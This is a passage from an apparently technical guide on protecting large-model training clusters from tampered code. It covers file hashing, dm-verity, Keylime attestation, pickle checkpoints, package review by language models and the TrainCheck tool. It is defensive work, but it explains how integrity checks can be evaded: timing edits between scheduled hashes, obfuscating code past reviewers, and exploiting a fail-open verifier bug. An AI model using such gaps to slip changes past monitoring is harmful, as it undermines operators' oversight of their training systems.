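| A compiled library in a scratch folder | Not checked | Checked | Not checked |
| A Python module in a scratch folder | Not checked | Usually not checked | Checked |
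| Text that a program passes to Python's `exec` | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| A GPU kernel compiled during the run | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Cloud customers can't yet get all of this ready-made. Microsoft combined dm-verity and IPE in Azure Linux with OS Guard, which also covers container layers, but in the public preview IPE logs violations without blocking them. The successor, Azure Container Linux, is generally available but doesn't include IPE yet. Microsoft has promised it for a later release. Azure will remove OS Guard's images on 10 March 2027. For now, a training team that wants enforcement has to set it up on its own machines.

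For most teams, I expect a full hash at the start plus dm-verity to be worth setting up first, because both work with unmodified Python.

 A custom interpreter needs rebuilding with every Python update.

### Caches, downloaded code and pickled files

Some code reaches a job without being part of the image. Compiled Python files are the simplest case. The option `-X pycache_prefix` makes Python keep them in a separate folder tree. If the gate mounts an empty folder there, Python ignores the compiled copies stored next to the source and compiles everything again. The option `--check-hash-based-pycs always` can't replace this step because it has no effect on the usual kind of compiled file, which contains no hash.

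GPU kernel caches also have to be empty or match the baseline. If a cache is empty, the first training steps are slower while the kernels compile, and the start gate can't check those kernels because they are compiled after it runs.

The closed network provides most of the protection against code that comes with a model. If the loading library tries to fetch a Python file from the hub, the download fails and the job stops with an error.

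Pickled files are harder to handle. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many older PyTorch checkpoints use it. A pickled file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can call other functions, so opening the file can run an attacker's code. Dower deliberately left pickles out of `open_code`, reasoning that they are not supposed to contain code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function accepts only tensors and a few simple types by default. Reviewers should look for `weights_only=False`, which removes that limit. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only numbers and their descriptions.

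Scanners can search a pickle file for dangerous instructions without loading it, but they flag some harmless models and miss some tampered ones, so a clean scan alone is a poor reason to admit a file.

The job's own checkpoints need separate treatment, since they didn't exist when the team signed the baseline. The storage system can hash each checkpoint on arrival and keep the hash where the training job can't edit it. When the job restarts, the gate compares the checkpoint with that record before anything loads it.

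### Sorting files before they reach the cluster

A start gate has to allow or block a training run quickly. Checking an unfamiliar model or package takes longer, so it is better done when the file first enters the organisation's storage. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate for this purpose. The gate allows a file, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has reviewed it, and records each decision.

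The gate uses signed claims attached to the file's hash. Training claims cover the data, code, dependencies, settings and hardware used to train a model, along with a record of the run. Release claims cover the model's identity and format, any code it contains, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs. The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and scans the file. If the organisation has a sandbox, the gate can also use the results of running the file there.

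Tan and colleagues describe a case in which a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code on loading. The gate applies its format rules, scans the file and quarantines it, with a note that the team should convert it or obtain a signature. If a test load in a sandbox then starts unexpected processes or contacts outside addresses, the gate blocks the file.

Quarantine is compatible with failing closed as long as no job can use a quarantined file, but people may get used to approving exceptions. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often this happens and how many harmless files the gate holds up, but their paper describes a design and has no results yet. The planned tests include a re-creation of the torchtriton attack. One proposed measure is lenient because it counts an attack step as covered if at least one of the gate's rules is triggered, even if the file still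 gets through.

### When to reuse an earlier check

Teams are tempted to reuse the last result of a slow check, such as a security scan or a short test training run, when nothing seems to have changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, studied when that is safe. They built a gate that fails closed and accepts an old result only if an authorised signer produced it recently enough, under the current rules, and for files with the same hashes.

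The gate was tested against nine manipulations, including an edited result, a result from another system and a team that signed its own test. It blocked eight. A simpler gate that checked only for valid signatures blocked three. A gate that released whenever all scheduled checks had passed, as many automated build systems do, blocked one. The extra checks take 0.4 milliseconds for nine results and 45 milliseconds for a thousand.

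All three gates missed the ninth case, in which a check depended on a file not listed among its inputs. To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 code changes from 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a pipeline step only when its listed inputs change. They compared several rules for deciding what to rerun. They counted a result as outdated if the project reused it after the code or settings behind it had changed.

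| Rerun a step when | Steps rerun | Changes with an outdated result | The same, counting environment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed input changes (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Imported code changes too | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Imported code or an environment file changes too | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A listed input changes, or any unlisted file does (then rerun all) | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

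Environment files include lockfiles and container recipes, so the last column matters most for dependencies. When these files were counted, about one change in eight left an outdated result in use under DVC's rule. Many of those results would have come out the same. In a sample of 40 cases from the 3.3%, 36 had a real missing input, but the change plausibly affected the result in only 14. The projects include coursework and personal experiments, and companies may keep better lists.

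Still, the problem occurs in serious software, such as the pipeline that the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, publishes for estimating property values there. Until August 2024, the pipeline's steps did not list their own scripts as inputs. After a developer corrected a line in the evaluation script in January of that year, DVC would have kept using the old statistics. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes before the maintainers completed the lists, and in none of the 141 after.

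Rerunning a random 10% of the reused steps as a spot check, and adding each missing input this revealed, removed at most 22% of the changes with outdated results. Collecting the imported code automatically from the start removed 87%.

A training team can avoid most of this by making the container digest an input to every slow check. Any change to a package then changes the digest and forces a new scan or test. The gate should still recompute file hashes at every start, because hashing takes seconds and an old result doesn't reflect later changes to the disk.

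## Watching for changes while training is under way

Once a job has passed the start gate, changing one of its files usually has no immediate effect, because a running Python process keeps imported modules in memory and doesn't read their files again. The change takes effect when something loads the changed file, such as a restart of the job, a new data-loading worker, a late import, or a compiler that builds a GPU kernel from it. Compiled libraries can be an exception. Linux reads them into memory piece by piece as the program needs them, so overwriting one in place can alter or crash a running program.

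The team therefore has some time to find most changes before they do harm. How much time depends largely on how often the job restarts.

### How often training restarts

Large runs restart several times a day. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, as cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer rates from Meta. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller job that went through 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because engineers kept improving the code.

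| Job | Published rate | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 2.6 hours, at eight GPUs per server |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| ByteDance, 1,000 GPUs | 28 runs in ten days | About 9 hours |

At the rate of Meta's smaller job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute figure implies that each server failed almost three times as often. At either rate, a job of this size would restart often enough that a changed file would soon be used. But a 96-machine job with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers would restart because of hardware and software faults only every four and a half days.

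A job must pass through the start gate again each time it restarts. If it restarts every 18 minutes, a 20-second hash of the container image takes up 1.9% of the time. Machines that kept their dm-verity volume mounted can skip the full read, because the kernel already checks each block against the approved root hash. The gate then only has to confirm that hash, the host's state and the launch settings.

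Both companies keep spare machines ready to replace failed ones, and ByteDance's spares test themselves before they join a job. A team can run the full gate check then, but should repeat the quick part when the machine joins, since days may have passed.

Salpekar and colleagues also divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that when a machine fails, only its group restarts while the others continue training. If 100,000 GPUs formed 25 groups, each group would restart about every 7.5 hours. The gate must then make sure that a returning group uses the same baseline as the groups still running. The returning group also copies the model's current state from GPUs in other groups instead of from storage, so the stored checkpoint hashes do not cover that copy, but comparing a hash of the state across several groups would.

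### How a machine reports what it has loaded

Between restarts, a team can use remote attestation, in which a machine sends a signed report of the software it has loaded and another machine checks it. On Linux, this takes three components. IMA, the kernel feature that can also block unapproved files, records what the machine loads. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the mainboard, protects the record from editing. Keylime, an open-source program, collects the record and compares it with an approved list.

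The record begins when the machine starts up. The firmware hashes the boot loader before running it, and the boot loader hashes the kernel. From then on, IMA hashes programs, libraries and kernel modules when the machine first loads them. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* shows log entries like these (hashes shortened):

```
10  7efd8e2a...  ima-ng  sha1:af78ea0b...  /usr/lib/systemd/libsystemd-shared-239.so
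10  784fbf69...  ima-ng  sha1:b0c601bf...  /etc/ld.so.cache
```

The 10 is a TPM register number. The next value is the hash of the log entry itself, and the last two columns are the file's hash and path.

An intruder with administrator rights could edit this log, but not the register. Programs cannot write a value of their choice into it. They can only extend it, which means that the TPM combines the old value with the new entry and stores the hash of both:

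```
new value = hash(old value + new entry)

after entries a, b and c:     hash(hash(hash(0 + a) + b) + c)
the same log without b:       hash(hash(0 + a) + c)
```

The two results differ, and the register returns to its starting value only when the machine reboots. An intruder who deletes entry b therefore leaves a log that no longer matches the register. Intruders can still add entries, but doing so doesn't remove the evidence.

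A check then works as follows:

1. Keylime's verifier, which runs on a separate machine, sends the training machine a random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with this number, using a key that never leaves the chip. The number prevents an intruder from sending an old report again.
3. A helper program on the training machine returns the signed values and the log.
4. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates the register value from the log and compares the two.
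5. It looks up each file's hash in the approved list.

If a hash is missing from the list, Keylime marks the machine as failed. In the documentation's example, somebody runs a new script as administrator, and the verifier flags that one file while 781 other entries pass. The verifier also stops querying the machine, so one harmless mismatch can end monitoring until somebody deals with it. The team should therefore treat a failed machine as unmonitored.

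*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype cloud that rents out whole physical servers and uses Keylime to check them continuously. The system detected a violation in under a second and cut off the machine after about three, and IMA caused no noticeable slowdown. The test is old and did not involve a GPU training job, but it suggests that attestation need not add much delay. Malicious code could still steal a password in three seconds, so attestation doesn't replace enforcement.

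The method is also used in production. Peters and Almasi (2021) report that IBM Cloud uses Keylime continuously and runs no customer's work on a machine until that machine has passed its checks. IBM's checks covered the firmware and operating system, which is less than a training team needs.

Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes keeping signed attestation records so that an auditor can later establish what a machine was running the day before, or test old records against a different policy. If a package turns out to be malicious three weeks after its approval, the team can remove its hash from a copy of the list of approved hashes, replay the records against that copy, and find every machine that loaded the package.

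### Gaps in the record

Keylime's example policy would miss most of a training job's dependencies. It makes IMA ignore overlayfs, the file system that most container software uses, and a comment in the policy recommends this for nearly all container hosts. It also excludes temporary file systems held in memory, so IMA measures mainly the host's own software.

Removing the exclusion would add the container's programs and compiled libraries, but not its Python modules. Combining attestation with dm-verity is simpler. Linux can write a dm-verity volume's root hash to the IMA log when it sets up the volume, so one entry covers every file in the image.

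A 2025 experimental case study by Ruffin and colleagues found other weaknesses in Keylime, according to the summary by Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) in *PRA-TLS*. Unexpected operating system updates made machines fail attestation although nobody had attacked them, and five vulnerabilities could let an attacker avoid detection. Ruffin and colleagues responded with dynamic policies, which regenerate the approved list instead of leaving it fixed. Sasaki and colleagues consider the problems mitigated, but add that the method still depends on continuous online monitoring.

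In February 2025, Nicholas Wang, a University of Illinois researcher testing Keylime in a simulated deployment, raised some of these problems on the Linux kernel's integrity mailing list. IMA generally records a file only once per boot. If Keylime's policy ignores the folder where the file first ran, the verifier may never check the file, even after someone moves it elsewhere. IMA may also add no new entry when someone restores an outdated version that ran earlier. Wang also asked about scripts that an interpreter runs, which IMA misses.

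The kernel developers who replied largely agreed. They said IMA does not track where a file is stored because any harm to a program would come from the file's contents. They had no good solution yet for the return of outdated versions. They had discussed letting records expire after a set time, so that IMA would record the file again, but nobody had submitted the code. For scripts, they pointed to the execution-check flag in Linux 6.14, which also lets IMA record a script if the interpreter uses the flag.

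A training team can avoid much of this trouble by excluding no folders from the policy and rebooting each host when switching to a new baseline. The reboot clears the log, and the new list omits the outdated hashes. Restarting only the job is not enough because the host usually keeps running. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, for example, only 5.6% of the interruptions were system reboots.

The TPM's report also has to come from the right machine. Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that Keylime does not by default verify which physical machine a TPM key belongs to, so the team needs its own inventory of keys. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs. No certification scheme exists for these virtual TPMs, so the customer has to trust the provider that they work correctly.

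The verifier can have bugs too. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-3674 (GCVE-0-2023-3674)* (2023) describes a flaw in Keylime's verifier. When the signature on a TPM report was invalid, the verifier logged an error but did not mark the machine as untrusted. Red Hat rated the severity as low, but for a team that relies on the result to admit machines, the check fails open. Teams should regularly send the verifier a deliberately invalid report and confirm that it blocks the machine.

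### Updating machines without false alarms

Legitimate updates also change hashes. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, explain why the new hashes are hard to list in advance. Packages often run installation scripts that edit system settings, and the result can depend on the order of installation. Security fixes also arrive at unpredictable times.

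Ozga and colleagues built a server that sits between monitored machines and the public package repositories. It rewrites unsafe installation scripts to make their results predictable, and signs the files so a verifier can recognise them after an update. This made 99.76% of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community repositories safe to install on these machines, and increased the repository's size by 3.6%.

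Their server also protects against outdated copies. It queries several mirrors for the current version and accepts the majority answer, so with five mirrors it tolerates two under an attacker's control. Reaching agreement among Alpine's official mirrors on three continents took up to 2.2 seconds. But the design assumes that the Linux distribution and its build process are trustworthy. A malicious package like LiteLLM 1.107.0, which the project's own pipeline published, would get a valid signature here too.

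Keylime offers a simpler tool that builds an approved list from a package repository. A team with an internal mirror can generate the list for an update and have two people approve it before any machine installs the update. Hosts in a training cluster should have automatic updates switched off, because an update that arrives before its approved list looks the same as tampering.

### Comparing machines with each other

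Machines with the same role should have the same files, so a team can also compare files across those machines. This needs no approved list, and it quickly reveals a single machine whose files somebody has edited or forgotten to update.

The comparison needs little data because each machine builds a hash tree over its files and reports only the 32-byte root hash, which comes to about 3 kilobytes for 96 machines. If one root differs, the checker checks the hash of each half of that tree, follows the half that differs, and repeats until it finds the changed file. This takes 18 rounds for 200,000 files.

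Agreement between machines is weaker evidence than a match with the baseline. If somebody tampers with a shared image or a package mirror, every machine receives the same altered file, so they all agree. Machines that read code from one shared folder will always match each other. A tampered kernel could also report hashes of clean files while running different ones, so the comparison should use hashes only from hosts that have passed attestation.

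Operators can also compare calculations across machines. Salpekar and colleagues had 37 interruptions from faulty numbers or silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without an error message. They traced these to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. To find such servers, they built a test that runs the same training steps on each one, with fixed data and deterministic operations. A server is suspect if its checkpoint differs from the others'. The test could also expose a tampered driver or library that changes results on one machine, provided the malicious code behaves the same way during the test as in training.

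Comparing the model's weights across groups of machines during the real run is of limited use, because the groups combine their gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, at every step. As Wan and colleagues point out, one corrupted gradient contaminates the update on all machines, so all groups end up with the same wrong weights.

### Changes that exist only in memory

File checks don't detect code that changes after it is loaded. Any imported Python module can replace a function in another module while the program runs, without changing the files on disk. Legitimate libraries also do this, for instance to substitute a faster version of an operation, so a replacement isn't proof of an attack.

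Pendergrass and McGill (2013) describe a technique, developed with the US National Security Agency, for repeatedly examining software while it runs. It can inspect the Linux kernel's memory for changes that a check of the kernel's files would miss. Each examination covers only the moment it takes place, so an intruder could make a change and undo it between examinations. The method also needs a description of what memory should look like, which is feasible for the kernel but much harder for a large Python program whose libraries generate and replace code as they run.

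The check also depends on who controls the layer below it. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews extensions of IMA that cover containers and text files, and notes that they all still need an uncompromised kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can interfere with the recording.

Preventing changes to the running training process is more practical than watching for them. Python 3.14 added a debugging feature that lets another process with sufficient rights run a script inside a running Python program. Teams can disable this feature when they build or start Python. They can also configure Linux to stop programs from attaching to each other as debuggers, and limit administrator access to training hosts.

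Frequent restarts also help. A restart clears memory and reloads the code from verified files, which removes any change that existed only in memory. The job then resumes from a saved checkpoint, so any effects the change has already had on the model remain.

### What a GPU can attest

The TPM's record covers the host's processor and operating system. GPUs and network cards run their own firmware, and in 2019 Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues found no standard way for an outside party to verify the firmware on such devices. According to Keylime's documentation, hardware authentication is expected to become more common as manufacturers adopt SPDM, a standard protocol for it.

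NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since the H100. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU signs a report of its firmware and settings with a key built into the chip, and a verifier compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA. The team should record the accepted firmware versions in its baseline and request a new report whenever a machine joins the training run.

Such a report does not cover the kernels that the GPU runs during training. A genuine GPU with correct firmware does not block malicious kernels, so the team still needs its checks on the compiler and the kernel cache.

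### Making approved changes during a run

Engineers also often change training code deliberately. Over three months, ByteDance's platform recorded 9,582 manual restarts to adjust code or data, 17.3% of all incidents. Its cluster management system, ByteRobust, records every change and tries to combine changes with restarts that would happen anyway. Wan and colleagues explain that urgent changes stop training at once, while others wait for the next failure, or for 24 hours if none occurs first.

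This schedule fits well with switching baselines only at a restart. But an approved change may wait up to a day to take effect, and someone could edit its files in the meantime. The start gate should therefore compare the files with the signed hashes when the change takes effect.

ByteRobust can save time by replacing code inside existing containers instead of creating new ones. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, this made recovery up to 11 times faster. But the container image's digest then no longer covers the code that runs. A team can keep the speed by putting its own training code on a small separate volume with its own root hash. Engineers then replace only that volume, and the much larger image with the dependencies stays read-only.

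ByteRobust can also return to earlier code when a new version seems to cause failures. That conflicts with the rule that machines refuse any baseline with a lower number, but the team can reissue the old list under a new number. If baseline 15 causes crashes, the team can issue the hashes from baseline 14 as baseline 16, after the usual two approvals.

After some manual restarts, ByteDance's engineers rerun the previous several training steps with the new code. If the change was meant only to make training faster, the loss, which measures the model's errors, should match the earlier values bit for bit. This check is useful for an approved update, but it requires deterministic training and would miss code that alters the model only after the repeated steps.

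### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose a checker hashes all files every T hours, and a change is equally likely at any moment between two checks. A change made x hours after a check stays undetected for T − x hours. Averaged over all values of x from 0 to T, that gives

```
average delay = (1/T) × ∫ (T − x) dx = T/2
```

For the table, each check takes 20 seconds and each training step also takes 20 seconds, about the average that Salpekar and colleagues report. The delays don't include the time the check takes.

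| Time between checks | Average delay | Longest delay | Steps trained in the average delay | Share of time spent hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 | 3.3% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 90 | 0.6% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 540 | 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2,160 | 0.02% |

Training continues during these checks, so the last column shows extra work for the disks and processors, not lost time. Hourly checks seem reasonable for most clusters. Checking every ten minutes saves 75 steps on average, which matters little if the team has to go back to an hourly checkpoint anyway.

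An intruder who knows when the hourly checks run can make a change just after one and undo it before the next. Each check can instead run at a random moment within its hour. The gap between checks then varies from almost nothing to almost two hours, and the average delay between a change and the next check rises from 30 to 35 minutes.

The formula also assumes that the change lasts until a check finds it. If a file is different for only five minutes, an hourly check has a one in twelve chance of catching it. The IMA log handles this case better because the kernel's record of a file stays in the log until the next reboot. The verifier finds the entry at its next query even if the intruder has already restored the original file. Hashing is still useful because it finds altered files that no program has loaded yet.

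Whenever every machine passes a complete check, the team should record the time and training step when the check began. The finishing time would be too late to use, because a file hashed in the first second could have changed before the last machine finished.

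## How the size of a change affects the chance of catching it

Hourly hashing finds a changed file no matter how small the change is. Other checks are more sensitive to size, and a change can be small in four ways.

| Size measured by | Small | Large | Checks it matters for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes changed | One digit in a settings file | A rewritten library | Human and automated review |
| Files changed | One added `.pth` file | New versions of every package | Spot checks of files |
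| Machines affected | One altered host in 1,000 | A tampered image on every host | Spot checks of machines, comparisons between machines |
| Effect on training | A few wrong numbers in one step | A model that stops learning | Monitoring of the training process |

The amount of code changed, the number of machines affected and the harm to training have little to do with each other. Changing one digit in a shared image affects every machine that uses it and could ruin the run, while an attacker could replace the whole notebook server in a container without affecting the model. A change that reaches more machines isn't always easier to find. Comparing machines with each other exposes one altered host but misses a tampered image that they all use.

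### Complete hashing

Flipping one bit changes a file's hash just as rewriting the whole file does, so the chance of catching a change depends on whether the file is hashed, not on the size of the change. A checker detects practically every change to the files it hashes correctly and none to the files it leaves out. An attacker can choose a file that was left out, so covering 99% of files doesn't cut the attacker's chances to 1%. A team gains more by searching for places it has missed, such as kernel caches and start-up files, than by switching to a stronger hash.

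The size of a change is a poor sign of intent, because an attacker can keep most of a file unchanged, while honest developers often rewrite a lot of it. Similarity hashes such as TLSH give similar files similar values, so a team could use them to ignore small differences and let routine updates pass without approval. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of malicious updates to the tools that AI agents use, tested this approach and found that a threshold loose enough to accept a large maintenance update also accepted all three malicious updates in the test.

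### Checking a random sample

When a complete check costs too much, a team can check a random sample. Suppose a share f of all files has changed, and a checker picks k files at random:

```
one file is unchanged:                1 - f
all k files are unchanged:            (1 - f)^k
at least one changed file turns up:   1 - (1 - f)^k
```

If 600 of an image's 60,000 files have changed, the changed fraction f is 0.01. The chance that k randomly chosen files are all unchanged is about 0.99^k. For a 99% chance of finding at least one changed file, 0.99^k must fall to 0.01, which gives k = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99. The checker therefore has to read about 460 files, less than 1% of the total.

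This formula allows the same file to be picked twice, which makes little difference in a small sample. But with only three changed files, it would require 92,000 checks, which is more than the number of files. If the checker never picks a file twice, the chance that k checks miss a given changed file is 1 − k/N, where N is the total number of files. The chance that they miss all m changed files is about (1 − k/N)^m. For three changed files, that chance falls to 1% at about 47,000 checks.

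| Changed files out of 60,000 | Chance of finding one by checking 600 | Files to check for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 99.8% | 460 |
| 60 | 45% | 4,400 |
| 3 | 3% | 47,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 59,400 |

Real attacks tend to fall in the lower rows. The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, added three malicious files to version 1.107.0, and a sample of 600 files would miss all three 97% of the time. A sample drawn from the baseline would never include added files, so the checker should draw from the files present. It should also compare the complete list of file names with the baseline every time, which requires no hashing.

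The same arithmetic applies to machines. If one machine in 1,000 is altered and the team checks 50 random machines each round, the chance of finding it is 5% a round. A 99% chance of finding it takes 90 rounds, or almost four days at one round an hour. If the team works through all 1,000 machines in a shuffled order, it reaches each one within 20 rounds. Reshuffling after every pass keeps the order unpredictable, but a machine checked first in one pass and last in the next goes 39 rounds between checks. Sampling files as well as machines makes detection much less likely. If the team checks 50 machines a round and 600 files on each, the chance of finding three changed files on one machine is about 0.15% a round.

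Sampling a container image saves too little time to justify the risk of missing a change, because hashing all 20 GB takes only about 20 seconds on each machine. Hashing model weights on GPUs, as Spoczynski and Melara propose, would make sampling unnecessary for many large files too. Sampling is still useful for checks that take hours of work or computing time, such as rebuilding packages from source, examining a process's memory or repeating training steps. It is also useful for very large datasets. Reading a petabyte at 20 GB a second would take 14 hours, but a sample can quickly reveal that someone has replaced 1% of the files.

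The team should choose the sample after the data is in place and keep the choice secret until the check begins. The formula no longer applies if an intruder can predict which files or machines will be checked next. Every check should also include the few places where one file can take over a whole job, such as the start-up folders.

### How well reviewers recognise malicious code

Hashes can't show whether an update is safe, because a new version is supposed to differ from the old one. A person or a program has to judge the changes, so the amount of changed code affects the chance of catching tampering.

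Language models can now do some of the detection. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on ten malicious and 93 harmless files from PyPI packages, with different prompts and settings. Only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting caught fewer than half of the malicious files, but in 51% of the combinations, most of the flagged files were harmless. The best model, GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes of either kind.

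False alarms matter more in practice than in this test because malicious updates are much rarer. A model that caught all ten malicious files but also flagged ten harmless ones would have a false-alarm rate of 11%. At that rate, a baseline update with 300 changed packages would produce about 32 false alarms. Reviewers who get that many will soon start to dismiss them.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on who handles them. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for Python packages that different users can adjust, from PyPI's maintainers to company security teams. A registry that receives thousands of uploads needs a very low false-alarm rate. A training team that updates 20 packages a month can use a more sensitive setting and have someone look at each alarm.

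Ryan and colleagues also used very small packages in their test. The malicious ones had a median length of 36 lines, and the researchers chose harmless ones of at most 260 lines to match them in size and fit the models' limited input. A typical update to a training library is much larger. In a second test, the models had to identify what made a package malicious, and they did worse on longer packages.

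That second test also shows that the models are better at detecting code with a recognisable form. They missed 29% of the cases in which a package ran a shell command, but 77% of the triggers that activate a payload only under certain conditions. Code that slightly changes how a library weights training examples is ordinary arithmetic with no suspicious form, so a reviewer has to know what the library is supposed to calculate to catch the change.

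### Small edits and large updates

*Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of ordinary code review, analysed 330,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 182 GitHub projects and counted the bugs that reviewers missed and developers later fixed. Changes of around ten files had the fewest missed bugs. Very small and very large changes had more, perhaps because very small ones give reviewers too little context and very large ones spread their attention too thin. Files that appeared later in the list also had more missed bugs, so a malicious edit in the last file of a long update would probably get less scrutiny than the same edit in the first. However, these rates come from honest mistakes and may not apply to attacks, where somebody has tried to hide the malicious code.

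Language models seem to review large changes less accurately than small ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models as code reviewers, scoring them with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The best model scored 0.847 on artificial examples but only 0.066 on real pull requests, which were about 20 times larger. When the changes were grouped by size, its score fell 15-fold from small changes to large ones. But the largest group had only 14 changes, and the real pull requests also had formatting noise and interactions between files. The models were small or have since been superseded, so the pattern is a better guide to current reviewers than the low scores are.

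Very large files cause a more basic problem because a scanner may not read all of them. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) examined 512 large JavaScript files. Existing scanners based on language models analysed only 69.1 to 85.7% of them because the rest were too long for the models. In June 2026, attackers tampered with the package ai-sdk-ollama, and the malicious file was so large that it could escape detection. It was 4.5 megabytes, mostly a list of more than 1.3 million numbers that the program decoded into code when it ran.

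The researchers, who work at the security company Socket, built a tool that decodes hidden code, separates bundled modules and removes parts irrelevant to the analysis. It raised coverage to at least 98.8% and cut the share of malicious files missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. The tool handles only JavaScript and doesn't look inside compiled libraries, which make up much of a training job. Scanners should report every file they skip, and the team should treat a skipped file as a failed check.

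A similar rule should reject code that nobody can read. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a language-model reviewer rejected 98.3% of malicious updates on average when the code was readable, but accepted obfuscated versions. Of two package scanners, one accepted all three obfuscated attacks and the other rejected all three because it couldn't inspect their contents. The rule works for Python packages, which seldom need to be obfuscated, but it would also block NVIDIA's closed libraries, so those need an exception.

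These studies give only weak support to the idea that small edits are harder to catch. Human reviewers missed more bugs in very small changes, but the language models did best on small ones. There is better evidence that a large legitimate update hides a small edit. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier research, which found that reviewers are more likely to miss a critical change when a pull request also contains unrelated ones. None of these studies planted the same malicious edit in updates of different sizes, which would be the most direct test.

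This is another reason to update one package at a time. Teams can also give automated reviewers one function or file at a time, which *Bigger Isn't Always Better* recommends as the most useful improvement. Someone still has to review the whole update afterwards, because an attacker can split malicious behaviour across files that each look harmless.

### Comparing what two versions do

Another approach is to ignore how much text has changed and compare what the two versions do. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) suggested looking for new abilities in an update, such as access to files, new processes or network connections. *Preflight* (2026) turns this into an automatic test. It runs the old and new versions of a package through the functions that an application actually uses and records what each version does:

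```
new behaviour = actions of new version, minus actions of old version
```

An unknown network address or a first attempt to read passwords gets a high severity rating, even if it comes from one added line. A 10,000-line rewrite that behaves as before raises no alarm. Comparing new behavior with old also avoids a common source of false alarms, because many harmless packages use the network and only a change in that use is flagged.

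This would work against most of the credential-stealing attacks of 2026, if the malicious code ran during the test. But a library can alter how a model learns without creating new files, processes or connections, so a team has to examine the training itself to detect the change.

### Checking that training follows its rules

The length of a code change has little to do with its effect on training. Leaving out the one call that clears the previous step's gradients can make training unstable. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that versions of ByteDance's training code several commits apart could produce identical numbers.

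Most teams watch the loss and similar averages, which can look normal despite a serious fault. In 2022, a library bug went unnoticed for ten days during the 3.5-month training run of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model trained on 384 GPUs. Some of the model's layers were copied to several GPUs and should have stayed identical, but the bug applied a limit on update size to only one of the copies, so they drifted apart.

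Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built a tool called TrainCheck to find such faults. It works in four steps:

1. It runs healthy training programs for a few steps and logs function calls and changes to the model and optimiser.
2. It proposes rules from a set of templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always updates the weights".
3. It tests each rule against the logs and works out when the rule applies. If it can't find a clear condition, it drops the rule.
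4. It checks the remaining rules continuously while the real job trains.

The rule that catches BLOOM's fault looks roughly like this:

```
rule:        a weight has the same value on every GPU
applies if:  the GPUs hold copies of that weight, not separate parts of it
```

TrainCheck learned this rule from a test run on two GPUs. When the researchers reproduced the fault, the tool reported it one step after it first occurred. It compares hashes of the weights, so a difference of 0.00000001 in a single number triggers an alarm. Here too, the size of a change doesn't affect whether hashing catches it, as long as the two values are supposed to be equal.

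TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real-world training errors within one step. None of the 20 had originally caused a crash or error message. Several monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size together detected two of the errors, and in both cases the model had stopped learning entirely.

Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 training programs without known bugs. The false-alarm rate was below 2% when the rules were learned from five or six programs, and below 5% when they were learned from two or three. One fault can break many rules, so an engineer may still have many violations to read. In one investigation the tool reported 100 violations; 52 were real, and most of the others were easy to dismiss. Checking 100 selected rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, though it slowed one very small test program by a factor of 1.6.

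Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, presented the tool to operators of large computer systems. For detecting tampering, it has several limits:

- It sees only Python code and interferes with PyTorch's compiler, so it misses changes inside GPU kernels.
- One of the two errors it missed corrupted the model only while saving a checkpoint, a place an attacker could also choose.
- If the example runs used a tampered library, the tool could learn the tampered behaviour as normal.
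- It runs inside the training process, where malicious code could switch it off.
- Code that skews the choice of training examples on every machine might break none of its rules.

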